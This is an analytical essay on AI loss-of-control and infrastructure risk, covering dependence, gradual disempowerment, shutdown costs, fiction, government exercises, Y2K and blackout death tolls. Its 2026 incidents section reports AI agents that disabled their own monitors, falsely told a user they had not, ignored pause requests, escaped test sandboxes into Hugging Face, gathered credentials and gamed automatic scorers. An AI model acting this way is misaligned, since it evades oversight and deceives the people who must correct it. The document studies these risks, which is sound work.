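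The playbook describes two ways an AI system could get into a position to act against the people who rely on it. People may give a capable system broad powers in a power grid, an army or an AI laboratory, because it works better that way or because competitors have done the same. The system may also get around its restrictions and acquire access that nobody meant to give it.

The cause could be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues something other than what people intended, or what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction. In their example, a rare string of letters made two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, explain the word "distribute" when someone asked what the string meant. They point out that solving alignment would not rule out such faults, so even an aligned system could trigger a disaster.

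Vulnerability concerns what an AI system can reach, and dependence concerns what people can do without it. An organisation is worst off when it is both vulnerable and dependent, but it can be one without the other. A bank that gives an AI agent control of every account is vulnerable even if its staff could run the branches by hand. A haulage firm that can't plan its routes without AI is dependent even if the AI can only suggest routes.

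Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths out of a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control, and they call every deployment "a roll of the dice". Their conclusion depends heavily on the word "eventually". Any event with a fixed chance above zero will happen if people wait long enough, but a chance of one in 10,000 a year adds up to only about 1 percent over a century. Their playbook doesn't estimate the chance, so its argument is a much stronger reason to limit what AI systems can reach than to expect a catastrophe soon.

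### Losing influence without an attack

People could also lose control without betrayal or sudden failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even when nobody consults them.

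Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove that need step by step. A company that keeps close human oversight falls behind one that lets AI decide. People whose work AI can do cheaply earn less, so they matter less as customers. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from AI can use the money to shape laws and opinions. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and perhaps end in human extinction.

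People would lose their own ability to deny service. Workers who strike withdraw a service that their employer depends on, and consumers who boycott a company withdraw their money. Both threats lose their force once the employer has another way to get the work done. Kulveit and colleagues note that even brutal regimes of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

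A gradual loss of control could also leave a society more vulnerable to a sudden one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. An insurance office that has let its clerks go and thrown out its paper forms has lost some of that resilience without being attacked.

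The weakest part of the account is how smoothly everything goes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this family of scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Wars, crashes, strikes and new laws might interrupt it. A bad AI outage might also persuade companies to keep their staff and paper forms, although decades of computer outages have not stopped companies from giving up such alternatives.

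### Why an off switch may not help

An operator can nearly always technically stop an AI model by shutting down the servers or revoking its access, but everyone who relies on the model then loses it at the same time.

Suppose a company suspects that the model running its warehouses is about to sabotage them, which would cost $1 billion. While the company still has trained staff, a shutdown costs $1 million. It should shut the model down if the chance of sabotage is more than one in 1,000, since

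break-even chance = cost of shutdown ÷ harm prevented.

Ten years later the staff have gone, and a shutdown costs $100 million, so the chance of sabotage has to exceed 10 percent to justify one. The sabotage might also do more damage by then, but even at $2 billion the break-even chance would be 5 percent, or 50 times what it used to be. An ambiguous warning that would once have justified shutting down the model no longer does. A manager may hesitate even longer than this calculation justifies, because the loss from a shutdown is certain and the sabotage might never come.

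In an extreme case, people would be unable to stop relying on AI systems that acted against them. In an interview, Filan and Christiano (2021) discuss what would happen after people had handed most of the world's work to something like 100 billion artificial employees. Christiano says that people would have no other options, that the system could stop them from reversing course, and that the AI systems, by then doing almost everything in the world, would not want them to.

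Fewer people may also be able to judge whether a shutdown is necessary. Christiano observes in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that someone who puts an AI system to work today often has to understand the job quite well, but that AI may take over the task of putting AI systems to work too.

Pausing an AI model is still fairly easy when few people use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. It also stopped training its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold, according to remarks by its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. These pauses delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, but no hospital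 or bank relied on an unreleased model. Deciding to withdraw a model would be much harder after a million businesses had built it into their work.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

In two incidents in October 2026, AI agents weakened the systems meant to watch them. On 3 October, an OpenAI agent repairing some software turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agent had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat program, and treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered three days later, an agent moving a program removed its monitor so that the program would match another one, then falsely told the user that it had not.

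Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and taken routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that they ran on different models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

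These cases suggest that safeguards can disappear during ordinary work, which is worrying for anyone who counts on monitoring to catch something worse. But the agents were doing separate jobs, and nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that they were in contact or had a common aim.

In July, OpenAI's agents coordinated with one another during internal security tests, breaking out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents assigned tasks to others, and some ran experiments to help the others even though this risked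 failing their own test.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as far from a single mind, since they got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. But it also reports that some agents drifted away from their own tasks and began to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is the closest thing so far to the influence-seeking that Christiano described, though the agents still seem to have done it to pass the test.

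In early July, the agents accidentally caused a small denial of service when their heavy activity knocked out an internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages. The incident did not affect OpenAI's products, so customers did not notice it.

Clark reports an earlier case, from June, in which researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents' assignment was to look things up on the web, but they had also found a way to post there, and they used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

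Both groups of agents were working on assigned tests or similar exercises, and the July agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. None of these incidents shows AI systems serving different customers coordinating with one another, let alone against the people who relied on them. The evidence from public use concerns agents acting alone. Common Dreams describes a British study by the Center for Long-Term Resilience that collected users' complaints on X about agents that lied or disobeyed. These complaints rose nearly fivefold in about six months, but more people were using agents by the end, and people post about the worst cases.

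### What stands in the way

Human operators are a safeguard, and in July they did stop the agents, but they were slow. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the investigation that uncovered the attack did not begin until 19 July. One team had seen messages between agents as early as May, and the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know what the messages meant. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 disclosed cases, most of them from May or June, which OpenAI did not discover or disclose until months later. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Operators who take weeks to notice a problem could still stop one that builds slowly, but not one that does its damage within hours.

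AI systems also depend on people, who run the power stations, replace broken chips and deliver diesel to the data centres. An AI system that wanted to keep running would have good reason not to wreck the society that maintains it. This is a strong argument against expecting a deliberate attack in the near future, and it will stay strong until machines can do most of that physical work. It doesn't apply to malfunctions, because they aren't deliberate. It is also a weaker argument against expecting AI systems to refuse to work, because a refusal can put pressure on people without destroying anything. People could respond by cutting off the power, but they would then lose the service themselves.

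The simplest objection is that no one has seen AI systems act together against people, despite billions of ordinary conversations and a great many agent tasks. This is good evidence about present systems in present conditions. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Christiano's theory predicts that the systems will behave well for as long as people can still correct them. But because the theory fits both good and bad behaviour, good behaviour doesn't support it either, and its defenders need other evidence.

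The incidents of 2026 show that agents can find one another, divide up work and get past safeguards, all of which a coordinated attack would require. But the cause seems more ordinary than a wish for power. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks that OpenAI's agents had probably earned rewards in training for cheating that the automatic scorer did not detect. In principle, a company can correct that by scoring more carefully. Cheating would be a much weaker explanation if agents kept gathering access after they had passed their test, or helped strangers' agents when they had nothing to gain by it.

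## How fiction and official exercises have imagined the failure

Nobody has yet seen AI systems act together against the people who rely on them, but Karel Čapek imagined such a revolt in his 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. Novelists and film-makers have since imagined many other ways for machines to fail, and government officials have rehearsed some of them since the 1990s. Each author has to decide what people relied on, what stopped it and why they couldn't manage without it, and we can compare those choices with later events. Stories and scripts can't show how likely a disaster is, though, because their authors can make anything happen.

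### Nobody left who can repair it

In E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light, music and conversation. They need respirators to visit the surface. The authorities eventually abolish respirators because fashionable people consider these visits pointless, and hardly anyone objects.

People have now lost their only fallback, years before anything serious breaks. They have also lost the knowledge to repair the Machine. Its designers left full instructions, but each of their successors has learned only a part. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the next generation of operators in automated plants.

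The breakdown begins with small defects. A strange sigh spoils the music, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bath water starts to stink. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, get no result, and after a while stop noticing. Then beds all over the world fail to appear, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Communication fails everywhere without warning, followed by the light and the air, and the people underground die, leaving only the exiles who have been living secretly on the surface.

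In "The Machine Stops", Forster describes the loss of alternatives convincingly, but his ending depends on nobody being able to repair the Machine. Although Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for the worst part of their October 2025 outage, they understood the system well enough to work one out within hours.

Isaac Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" (1958) imagines dependence on computers without a breakdown. Everyone uses pocket computers, and people have forgotten that they can do arithmetic without them. Myron Aub, a low-ranking technician, works out how to multiply on paper by studying how computers do it. His country is fighting a long war, and its generals are delighted because they can put a man who calculates inside a missile, which is cheaper than using a computer. Aub kills himself after hearing their plans.

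Asimov is more hopeful than Forster about lost skills, since Aub recovers one by studying the computers that replaced it. But Aub had plenty of time and working computers, and he would have had neither in an emergency.

### Machines that rebel and machines that stop

In *R.U.R.*, artificial workers called robots do most of the world's work and fight its wars. They outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and people have stopped having children. The robots seize the weapons, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Their manifesto orders them to save the factories, railways and mines and then go back to work, so that these services keep running after the people they served are gone.

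In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots' manufacturers live on an island and have lost contact with the outside world. They stop worrying when the mail boat arrives exactly on time, and one of them declares that if the timetable holds good, everything else does too. But robots are running the boat, and it carries only leaflets calling for the death of mankind. The islanders cannot tell from the mail service's availability who controls it.

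Čapek also anticipated two later arguments about shared designs. A scientist had made a few hundred robots more irritable, about one in every million. The company's business manager thinks so few can't have mattered, but the leader of the revolt is one of them. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, 14 agents out of 100 were enough to spoil nearly half the results. The company's director also plans to build factories in every country, so that robots with different languages will hate one another and never unite. His plan resembles Dan Geer's case against monoculture, though it relies on hatred and comes too late to prevent the revolt.

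In the play *R.U.R.*, the robots can't reproduce, and only people know how to make them. The manufacturers count on this for protection, but the robots attack before realizing they need people. By the time they do, the director's wife has burned the only instructions. Eight million robots die in the following year, and the survivors offer Alquist the whole earth for the formula. AI systems today also depend on people for power and repairs, but as in the play, such dependence deters only an attacker who knows about it.

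In 1966 the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, who later won a Nobel Prize, published *The Tale of the Big Computer* under the name Olof Johannesson. In the book, computers stop working rather than rebel. According to a page on the funding site Manifund, it began as a bedtime story for children and later stirred debate among politicians and intellectuals. In a passage quoted by the digital art organisation Rhizome, the narrator describes life on earth as "a lengthy, troublesome detour" that nature had to take to produce computers.

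The back cover of a 1969 paperback, reproduced in Schlock Value's *The End of Man?*, describes a world in which the computers stop, heat, food and communication are cut off, and most people die. Nobody knows whether human error or a plot by the computers caused this. The computers that take over afterwards can build more of themselves, so they no longer need humans.

In Alfvén's disaster, every essential service fails everywhere and none has a fallback, which makes it an extreme common-mode failure. Real failures have been much narrower. Even CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed less than 1 percent of Windows machines. Still, eleven years after the book came out, Sweden's SÅRK committee began to study a milder version of the same problem.

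Warwick Collins's novel *Computer One* (1993) is closer to the present debate about AI. A worldwide network does most of the work while people live at leisure. A biologist argues that the network could decide to destroy people because they might one day threaten it, even if it didn't hate them. The argument assumes the network wants to keep running and can maintain itself without human help. Machines still can't do most of that maintenance, so a network that reasoned this way today would have good reason to wait before attacking people.

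### Attacks on connected systems

In more recent stories, an attacker often exploits the connections between systems. Examples include the television miniseries *Battlestar Galactica* (2003), the film *Live Free or Die Hard* (2007), Marc Elsberg's novel *Blackout* (2012) and the film *Leave the World Behind* (2023), based on Rumaan Alam's novel.

| | What people depend on | How it stops | Who survives |
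|---|---|---|---|
| *Battlestar Galactica* | Networked warships that defend twelve planets | Machines that humans once built shut the ships down through a back door in their navigation software, then bomb the planets | About 50,000 people out of billions, who escape in a group of ships |
| *Live Free or Die Hard* | Transport, finance, telephones and power | A former government security expert attacks them one after another to cover a theft | Nearly everyone |
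| *Blackout* | Electricity in Europe and later the United States | Attackers cut off homes through smart meters and sabotage the software of power stations | Most people, though many die in an outage of about two weeks |
| *Leave the World Behind* | Phones, the internet, navigation and self-driving cars | Unknown attackers cut communications, and planes, ships and cars crash | Two families in a house on Long Island, at least for now |

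In *Battlestar Galactica*, the warship Galactica survives because it is old and about to become a museum, and because its commander has never let anyone network its computers. Its newest fighters go dead, but the old ones from the museum display still fly. The rest of the fleet had modernised for good reasons. A navy that kept every ship like Galactica would be less efficient day to day, but keeping only a few such ships would cost much less.

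The villain of *Live Free or Die Hard* is less believable. He disables a country's main systems within about a day and controls the effects closely enough to steal a fortune in the confusion. He has speed, intensity and control at once, the three qualities that trade off against each other in Lennart Maschmeyer's trilemma. The film-makers credited a 1997 *Wired* article on information warfare, so the film drew at least partly on the official worries of the time.

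Elsberg's *Blackout* is more convincing about the consequences of a power failure than about its cause. The first evening without power is mostly an inconvenience, and the real suffering starts later, when fuel, water and food run short. The attack resembles the one Princeton researchers simulated six years later with a botnet of air conditioners, except that Elsberg's attackers cut demand instead of raising it. Both attacks face the objection that automatic protection would usually contain the damage, so the novel's opening is unlikely but not absurd.

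The families in the film *Leave the World Behind* never learn who is attacking them. Leaflets in different languages point to different enemies, and one character describes a plan to isolate people, confuse them and wait for them to turn on one another. The confusion is realistic, but it is much less certain that neighbours would turn on one another so quickly, and the film ends without showing whether they do.

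### The Day After... in Cyberspace, 1995

In 1995 the US Defense Department asked RAND to help it think about attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes the resulting exercise, "The Day After... in Cyberspace", which RAND ran six times between January and June. More than 170 people took part, including generals, senior civil servants and executives of telephone and computer companies.

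Players acted as advisers to the president and worked through three steps. The first took place as a crisis was building, and the second after a major attack. In the third, they returned to the present and discussed what the government should do to prevent such a crisis.

The script was set in the spring of 2000, with Iran threatening Saudi Arabia and the United States preparing to send troops. Most of Cairo lost power for several hours, telephones failed in northern California and Oregon, and a Saudi refinery exploded. In Maryland, a fast passenger train hit a freight train that was on the wrong track, apparently because someone had tampered with the railway's computers, and more than 60 people died. Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996) adds that cash machines malfunctioned in Georgia and CNN lost its satellite signal.

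The players had about 50 minutes to revise a memo to the president on the first step. Nobody could tell them whether Iran was testing its methods, was beginning a campaign or had already done most of what it could. American opponents of the war might also have been responsible for some of the incidents.

Players widely agreed that one office close to the president should take charge and start by assessing the risk. They also liked the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the smallest set of systems, procedures and laws that would keep the country working during an attack, though they weren't sure how to create one. They didn't think shutting down an infrastructure would be an effective defence, and some doubted the government could do it in a crisis.

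Nextgov also quoted two critics. John Pescatore, a security specialist, dismissed the central office as a "bureaucratic" response. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists thought it was a bad idea to protect the government's networks while leaving everyone else's open to attack. But Molander and colleagues also wanted tax breaks and rules to encourage private owners to protect their own systems, so Pike's objection applies only to a narrower version of the plan.

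The players never agreed on how serious the threat was, but they generally took it more seriously as the exercise went on. They may have learned about real weaknesses, but they had also just spent hours reading about train crashes and explosions. The designers acknowledged deliberately packing the most severe threats they could find into a short period. The change of opinion is therefore weak evidence about the threat. *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), a shorter summary by the same three researchers, described the problem as still largely hypothetical and noted that players did not want to overreact.

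### Eligible Receiver, 1997

In June 1997 the US military ran an exercise that included real hacking. A team from the National Security Agency played attackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba to force the United States to change its policies towards those countries. In *Eligible Receiver 97*, Martelle (2018) used declassified documents to describe parts of the exercise that the military had kept secret for two decades.

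The attackers first targeted the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities, then the military's telephones and computers. The scenario also included physical attacks. Role-players hijacked a ship at sea, and the script had attackers strike two satellite tracking stations, in Guam and Hawaii, and take four civilians hostage at one of them.

The team used ordinary equipment and tools from the internet. SC Magazine, drawing on a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reports that the team entered the military's national command centre on the first day and the Defense Department's whole network within four days. Many systems had very simple passwords or none. The team's targeting chief later said that the team had used only about 30 percent of what it had ready.

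Eligible Receiver is much stronger evidence about military computers than about the power supply. Martelle says the team showed it could compromise civilian networks, but describes the attacks on power systems as fictional. Getting into a utility's network doesn't prove that an intruder can keep a city's power off, so the exercise didn't show that hackers could black out eight cities.

The defenders also struggled to decide who should respond. A Marine Corps general observed that it was hard to tell a crime from a military attack, which made it hard to choose between the police and the armed forces. A few months later, hackers broke into real military computers in an incident known as Solar Sunrise. A Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing concluded that this had confirmed the exercise's findings, including the lack of an effective warning system. The military was right that its defences were weak,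 but it would have been wrong to infer a powerful enemy, because the hackers turned out to be teenagers.

As a result of the exercise, the Defense Department set up its first joint command for defending computer networks in December 1998, which eventually became US Cyber Command. Herb Lin of Stanford University, quoted in E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*, thought the exercise was useful because it caught the attention of people who would otherwise have ignored the problem.

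### The year 2000 problem

RAND had set its imaginary crisis in the spring of 2000, but a real test came that January, without an attacker. To save memory, many programmers had stored years as two digits, so a program might read "00" as 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1965 was minus 65 years old. A vast number of programs had the same kind of flaw, and many would encounter it on the same night. Unlike the victims of an attack, their owners knew the date years in advance.

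The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. The US federal government spent more than $8 billion. These figures are rough, partly because many organisations used the deadline as a reason to replace old computers they would soon have replaced anyway.

Very little failed when the date changed to 2000. Thousands of card machines in British shops stopped working a few days before the change because they checked dates slightly ahead, and staff went back to paper slips. A faulty repair disrupted the processing of data from American spy satellites for about three days.

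Perhaps the worst harm came from hospital software in Sheffield, England, that kept running but began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women. It gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Four women had babies with the condition after the hospital told them their risk was low. Staff did not find the error until May.

People still disagree about why so little went wrong. Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, point out that countries such as Italy, and many small firms, prepared far less than the United States but had little more trouble. The British software engineer Martyn Thomas, who worked on the problem, argues that little went wrong because engineers found serious faults in tests and corrected them in time.

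The comparison with Italy is less conclusive than it looks, because Italian firms bought much of their software from the same suppliers as everyone else, and those suppliers had often corrected it for all their customers. Sharing a supplier can spread repairs as easily as faults. But this doesn't explain why the power stayed on in places that had barely checked their local equipment. Most likely, many business programs did need repair, but the predictions of widespread power cuts and social collapse were exaggerated.

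An invented example shows how the repairs could be worthwhile even if much of the money was wasted. A company has 100 computer systems, each with a 10 percent chance of containing a serious date error. Checking and correcting a system costs $100,000. Ten of the systems are vital, and a failure in one would cost $5 million. The expected loss is $500,000 each, so checking them is worthwhile. A failure in any of the other 90 would cost only $20,000 to fix afterwards. The expected loss is $2,000 each, so it makes more sense to wait and fix any that fail. Checking everything costs $10 million, while checking only the vital systems costs $1 million, plus an expected $180,000 for repairs to the rest.

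The $20,000 is the weak point in that calculation. If thousands of companies waited and their systems all failed on the same morning, they would compete for the same programmers, and repairs would cost more and take longer. That risk justified some extra spending, though probably not a full check of every minor system.

The year 2000 problem shows that people can remove a shared flaw when they know about it, have years to prepare and are frightened enough to pay for the fix, but it is weak evidence of how they would cope with a surprise.

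### Robot Insurgency, 2025

RAND has since adapted its "Day After" exercises to advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, held over two months from the spring of 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played the president's senior national security advisers.

The first turn began after a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had confirmed that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computers worldwide and taking over factories, and their goals were unknown.

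The players' choices in the first turn depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If rogue AI agents were responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so a wrong guess could start a conflict with the country whose help it most needed. Players therefore looked for measures that would help in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

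In both turns, the players wanted to shut down infected machines but did not know which ones to choose, whether the government had the means, or how to coordinate quickly with the companies that had built them. Players in one session also realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed for the response. Players proposed counterattacks ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could destroy many of the electronics people were trying to save. Some thought civilians might have to smash dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

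These reactions are weak evidence of what a real government would do. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and 11 of those were in the same session. In another session, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. The script also assumed the most doubtful part of the scenario, that AI agents could spread so far and control so much. Smith and colleagues meant the exercise to reveal gaps in preparation, and it did that well, because the government would face many of the same gaps even if the attackers were human.

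The script may have been too optimistic about detection. Investigators in the exercise identified the AI agents within a week. OpenAI took about three weeks after the first alert to start the investigation that uncovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face, although that attack was very different from the scripted one.

According to Girven, RAND had run exercises on nine AI crises, including Robot Insurgency, 52 times in about a year. In some newer exercises, human attackers direct the AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals exploited a fictional government-backed AI model. In CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise, members of the US Congress faced an AI agent of the same name, which was trained on Chinese doctrine and played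 Beijing. These scripts are closer to the attacks the FBI and the NCSC reported in late 2026, in which people still chose the targets.

### Which assumptions held up

The exercises were right that victims may not know what has hit them. Cloudflare's engineers suspected a botnet when one of their own files had caused the outage, and many people in Spain suspected hackers when the grid failed. Most of the scripts had a culprit to find, but neither of these real failures involved an attacker. A failure without an attacker offers little drama for a novel and few decisions for officials to make in an exercise.

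Sulmeyer observes in *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had the broad, sustained effects that theorists, journalists and the US government long predicted. Attackers could not reliably foresee what their operations would do and had too few experts to run them at scale. AI agents may ease the shortage of experts, so this record is less reassuring than it was a few years ago. A Cato Institute chapter about an imaginary Iranian cyberattack in late 2013 offers a more sceptical scenario that has aged well. In it, the damage was serious but unlikely to be catastrophic, and a hasty overreaction could have made it considerably worse.

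RAND's designers came close in their choice of enemy and region. Iran did attack computing infrastructure during a war in the Gulf, 26 years after the date in their script, but it used drones and missiles. Molander and colleagues also concluded that networks made distance irrelevant, but distance mattered a great deal to customers of the data centres damaged in 2026, because copies of their data outside the Gulf survived.

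*Battlestar Galactica* was right that older or separate systems can survive an attack on connected ones. When hackers disabled Viasat's modems in 2022, Enercon's wind turbines kept running on their own controls, and Ukraine's army reportedly relied mainly on landlines. Forster's fear also has some support, since people do lose skills and get rid of fallbacks when a machine works well. But engineers have so far repaired every major computer outage, and nothing like Čapek's revolt has happened.

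The biggest omission is recovery, since most of these works end when civilisation collapses or the hero stops the villain. Recovery can be the longest part of a real attack, as it was for Change Healthcare, which took about nine months to fully restore its claims service.

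## How much harm a long outage could do

Most of the known harm during Change Healthcare's nine-month recovery was financial, because patients could still get care. Nine months without electricity would do far more harm. For a given service, an outage ten times as long can do much more than ten times the harm.

Suppose 3,000 people in a town take a daily medicine and each collects 30 days' supply at a time. If their collection dates are spread evenly through the month, another 100 people run out each day the pharmacy stays shut. In total, they miss 600 doses after three days and 46,500 after 30 days, about 78 times as many.

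Some reserves run out all at once. A hospital generator with four days of fuel protects patients for four days and then stops. People also adapt, for example by moving in with relatives who have power, so some kinds of harm slow down. The daily harm from a short outage is therefore a poor guide to the daily harm from a long one.

### The order in which supplies run out

No large modern country has lost all its power for months, so a timeline has to combine planning rules, evidence from shorter outages and some guesswork. This one assumes that electricity fails across a whole region and little help arrives from outside.

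| | Hours | Days | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backup power** | Batteries run down | Hospital generators need more diesel | Generators built for short use start to break |
| **Mobile masts** | Masts without generators go silent | The other masts need diesel | Repair crews run short of parts |
| **Water** | Upper floors lose their supply | Pumping and treatment plants need diesel | Treatment chemicals run short |
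| **Pharmacies** | Tills and patient records stop working | By day three, a tenth of patients with 30-day supplies have run out | Half have run out by day 15, and everyone by day 30 |
| **Food** | Refrigerators warm up after about four hours | Full freezers thaw after about two days | Shops sell only what lorries can still bring |
| **Fuel** | Most filling stations can't pump | Stations with generators sell out | Pipelines and refineries have to restart before stocks recover |

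The evidence is best for the first hours of an outage. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* notes that the city's 2003 blackout stopped refrigerators, lifts, and the pumps that supply drinking water in buildings with more than six floors. The times for refrigerators and freezers come from US food-safety advice. A rule that US regulators adopted in 2007, after Hurricane Katrina, is a useful guide for mobile masts. It would have required eight hours of backup power at most sites, but it never took effect, so some masts may have less.

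Some people can't go even a few hours without power. Somebody uses electric medical equipment in 7.6 percent of New York households, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

Backup power can also fail without anyone noticing in time. *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow (2008), describes how the telephone company AT&T tried to switch a New York station to its own generators in September 1991. A wrongly set protective device stopped the generators from supplying power, and the batteries took over. They lasted six hours, but nobody noticed the station was running on them until they were nearly empty, because some alarms didn't work and the three people responsible were away at a class about a new alarm system. The region's air traffic controllers lost contact with their pilots, and airlines cancelled more than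 400 flights.

After the first day, most of what the table lists depends on diesel. Under American accreditation rules, hospitals must plan for 96 hours without outside help, but they don't have to store that much fuel. Suppose a region has 400 hospitals, phone masts and water plants in total, each with four days of diesel, and its tankers can make 40 deliveries a day. That is enough if one site loses power, but if they all do, they need 100 deliveries a day, and the tankers can keep only 160 sites running. Generators with different owners can therefore fail together because they share a fuel supply.

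Fuel can run out even while the electricity is on. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut its pipeline for about six days after a ransomware attack. Thousands of filling stations ran dry, largely because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

The entries for later weeks are mostly inferred. After months, the main shortages would probably be of goods that require electricity to make, such as spare parts, medicines and fertiliser.

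### Measured deaths in blackouts

New York lost power on the afternoon of 14 August 2003, in hot weather. The city's health department counted six deaths during the two-day blackout, mostly from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Simply Statistics' *The power of power* (2012). Anderson and Bell (2012) put the number at about 90.

Their estimate counts excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected without the blackout. They fitted a statistical model to the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent during the blackout and deaths from disease by 25 percent. Deaths clearly increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 28 to 287 percent for accidents and from 12 to 41 percent for disease.

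Official counts include only deaths that someone has linked to the disaster. If a man with heart disease collapses after climbing twelve flights of stairs, his death may look like any other heart attack. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists other suggested causes, including slower ambulances, closed pharmacies, heat and air pollution.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 gives a second measurement. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout. On the day of the blackout and the two days after it, Spain had about 167 more deaths than predicted, with a 95 percent interval from 28 to 300. Officials had confirmed seven deaths from the blackout. Women aged 85 or older accounted for 98 of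 the extra deaths. Portugal had no clear increase in deaths.

Over the whole week, the Spanish estimate falls to 72 extra deaths, with an interval from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. The estimate may be lower because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. A longer period also contains more random variation, which could hide a real increase. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same blackout, estimated 147 extra deaths over three days, but its estimate was also consistent with no extra deaths.

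The two studies imply different percentage increases in deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou call their 167 extra deaths a 2.4 percent increase. But García-García and colleagues' figures imply that Spain would normally have had about 3,500 deaths in those three days, so 167 more would be an increase of nearly 5 percent.

New York had about 11 extra deaths per million people, roughly three times Spain's rate. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that mild weather helps explain Spain's lower rate. Most of Spain also had its power back by that night.

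*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* followed Florida nursing home residents for longer, after Hurricane Irma in 2017. Residents of homes that lost power were about 25 percent more likely to die within seven days and 10 percent more likely to die within 30. On these rounded figures, the extra deaths continued after the first week, since 25 percent of a week's usual deaths is less than two days' worth and 10 percent of a month's is three days' worth. The smaller percentage over 30 days therefore doesn't show that the early deaths had only come a little sooner. Homes that lost power may also have suffered more from the storm itself, so the outage may not explain the whole difference.

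Puerto Rico comes closest to a test of months without power. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of its grid in September 2017, and some customers waited nearly a year for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, or about 900 per million people, roughly 80 times the rate in New York's 2003 blackout. The storm also wrecked homes and roads, so nobody can say how many of those deaths the outage caused.

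### Measured deaths in ransomware attacks

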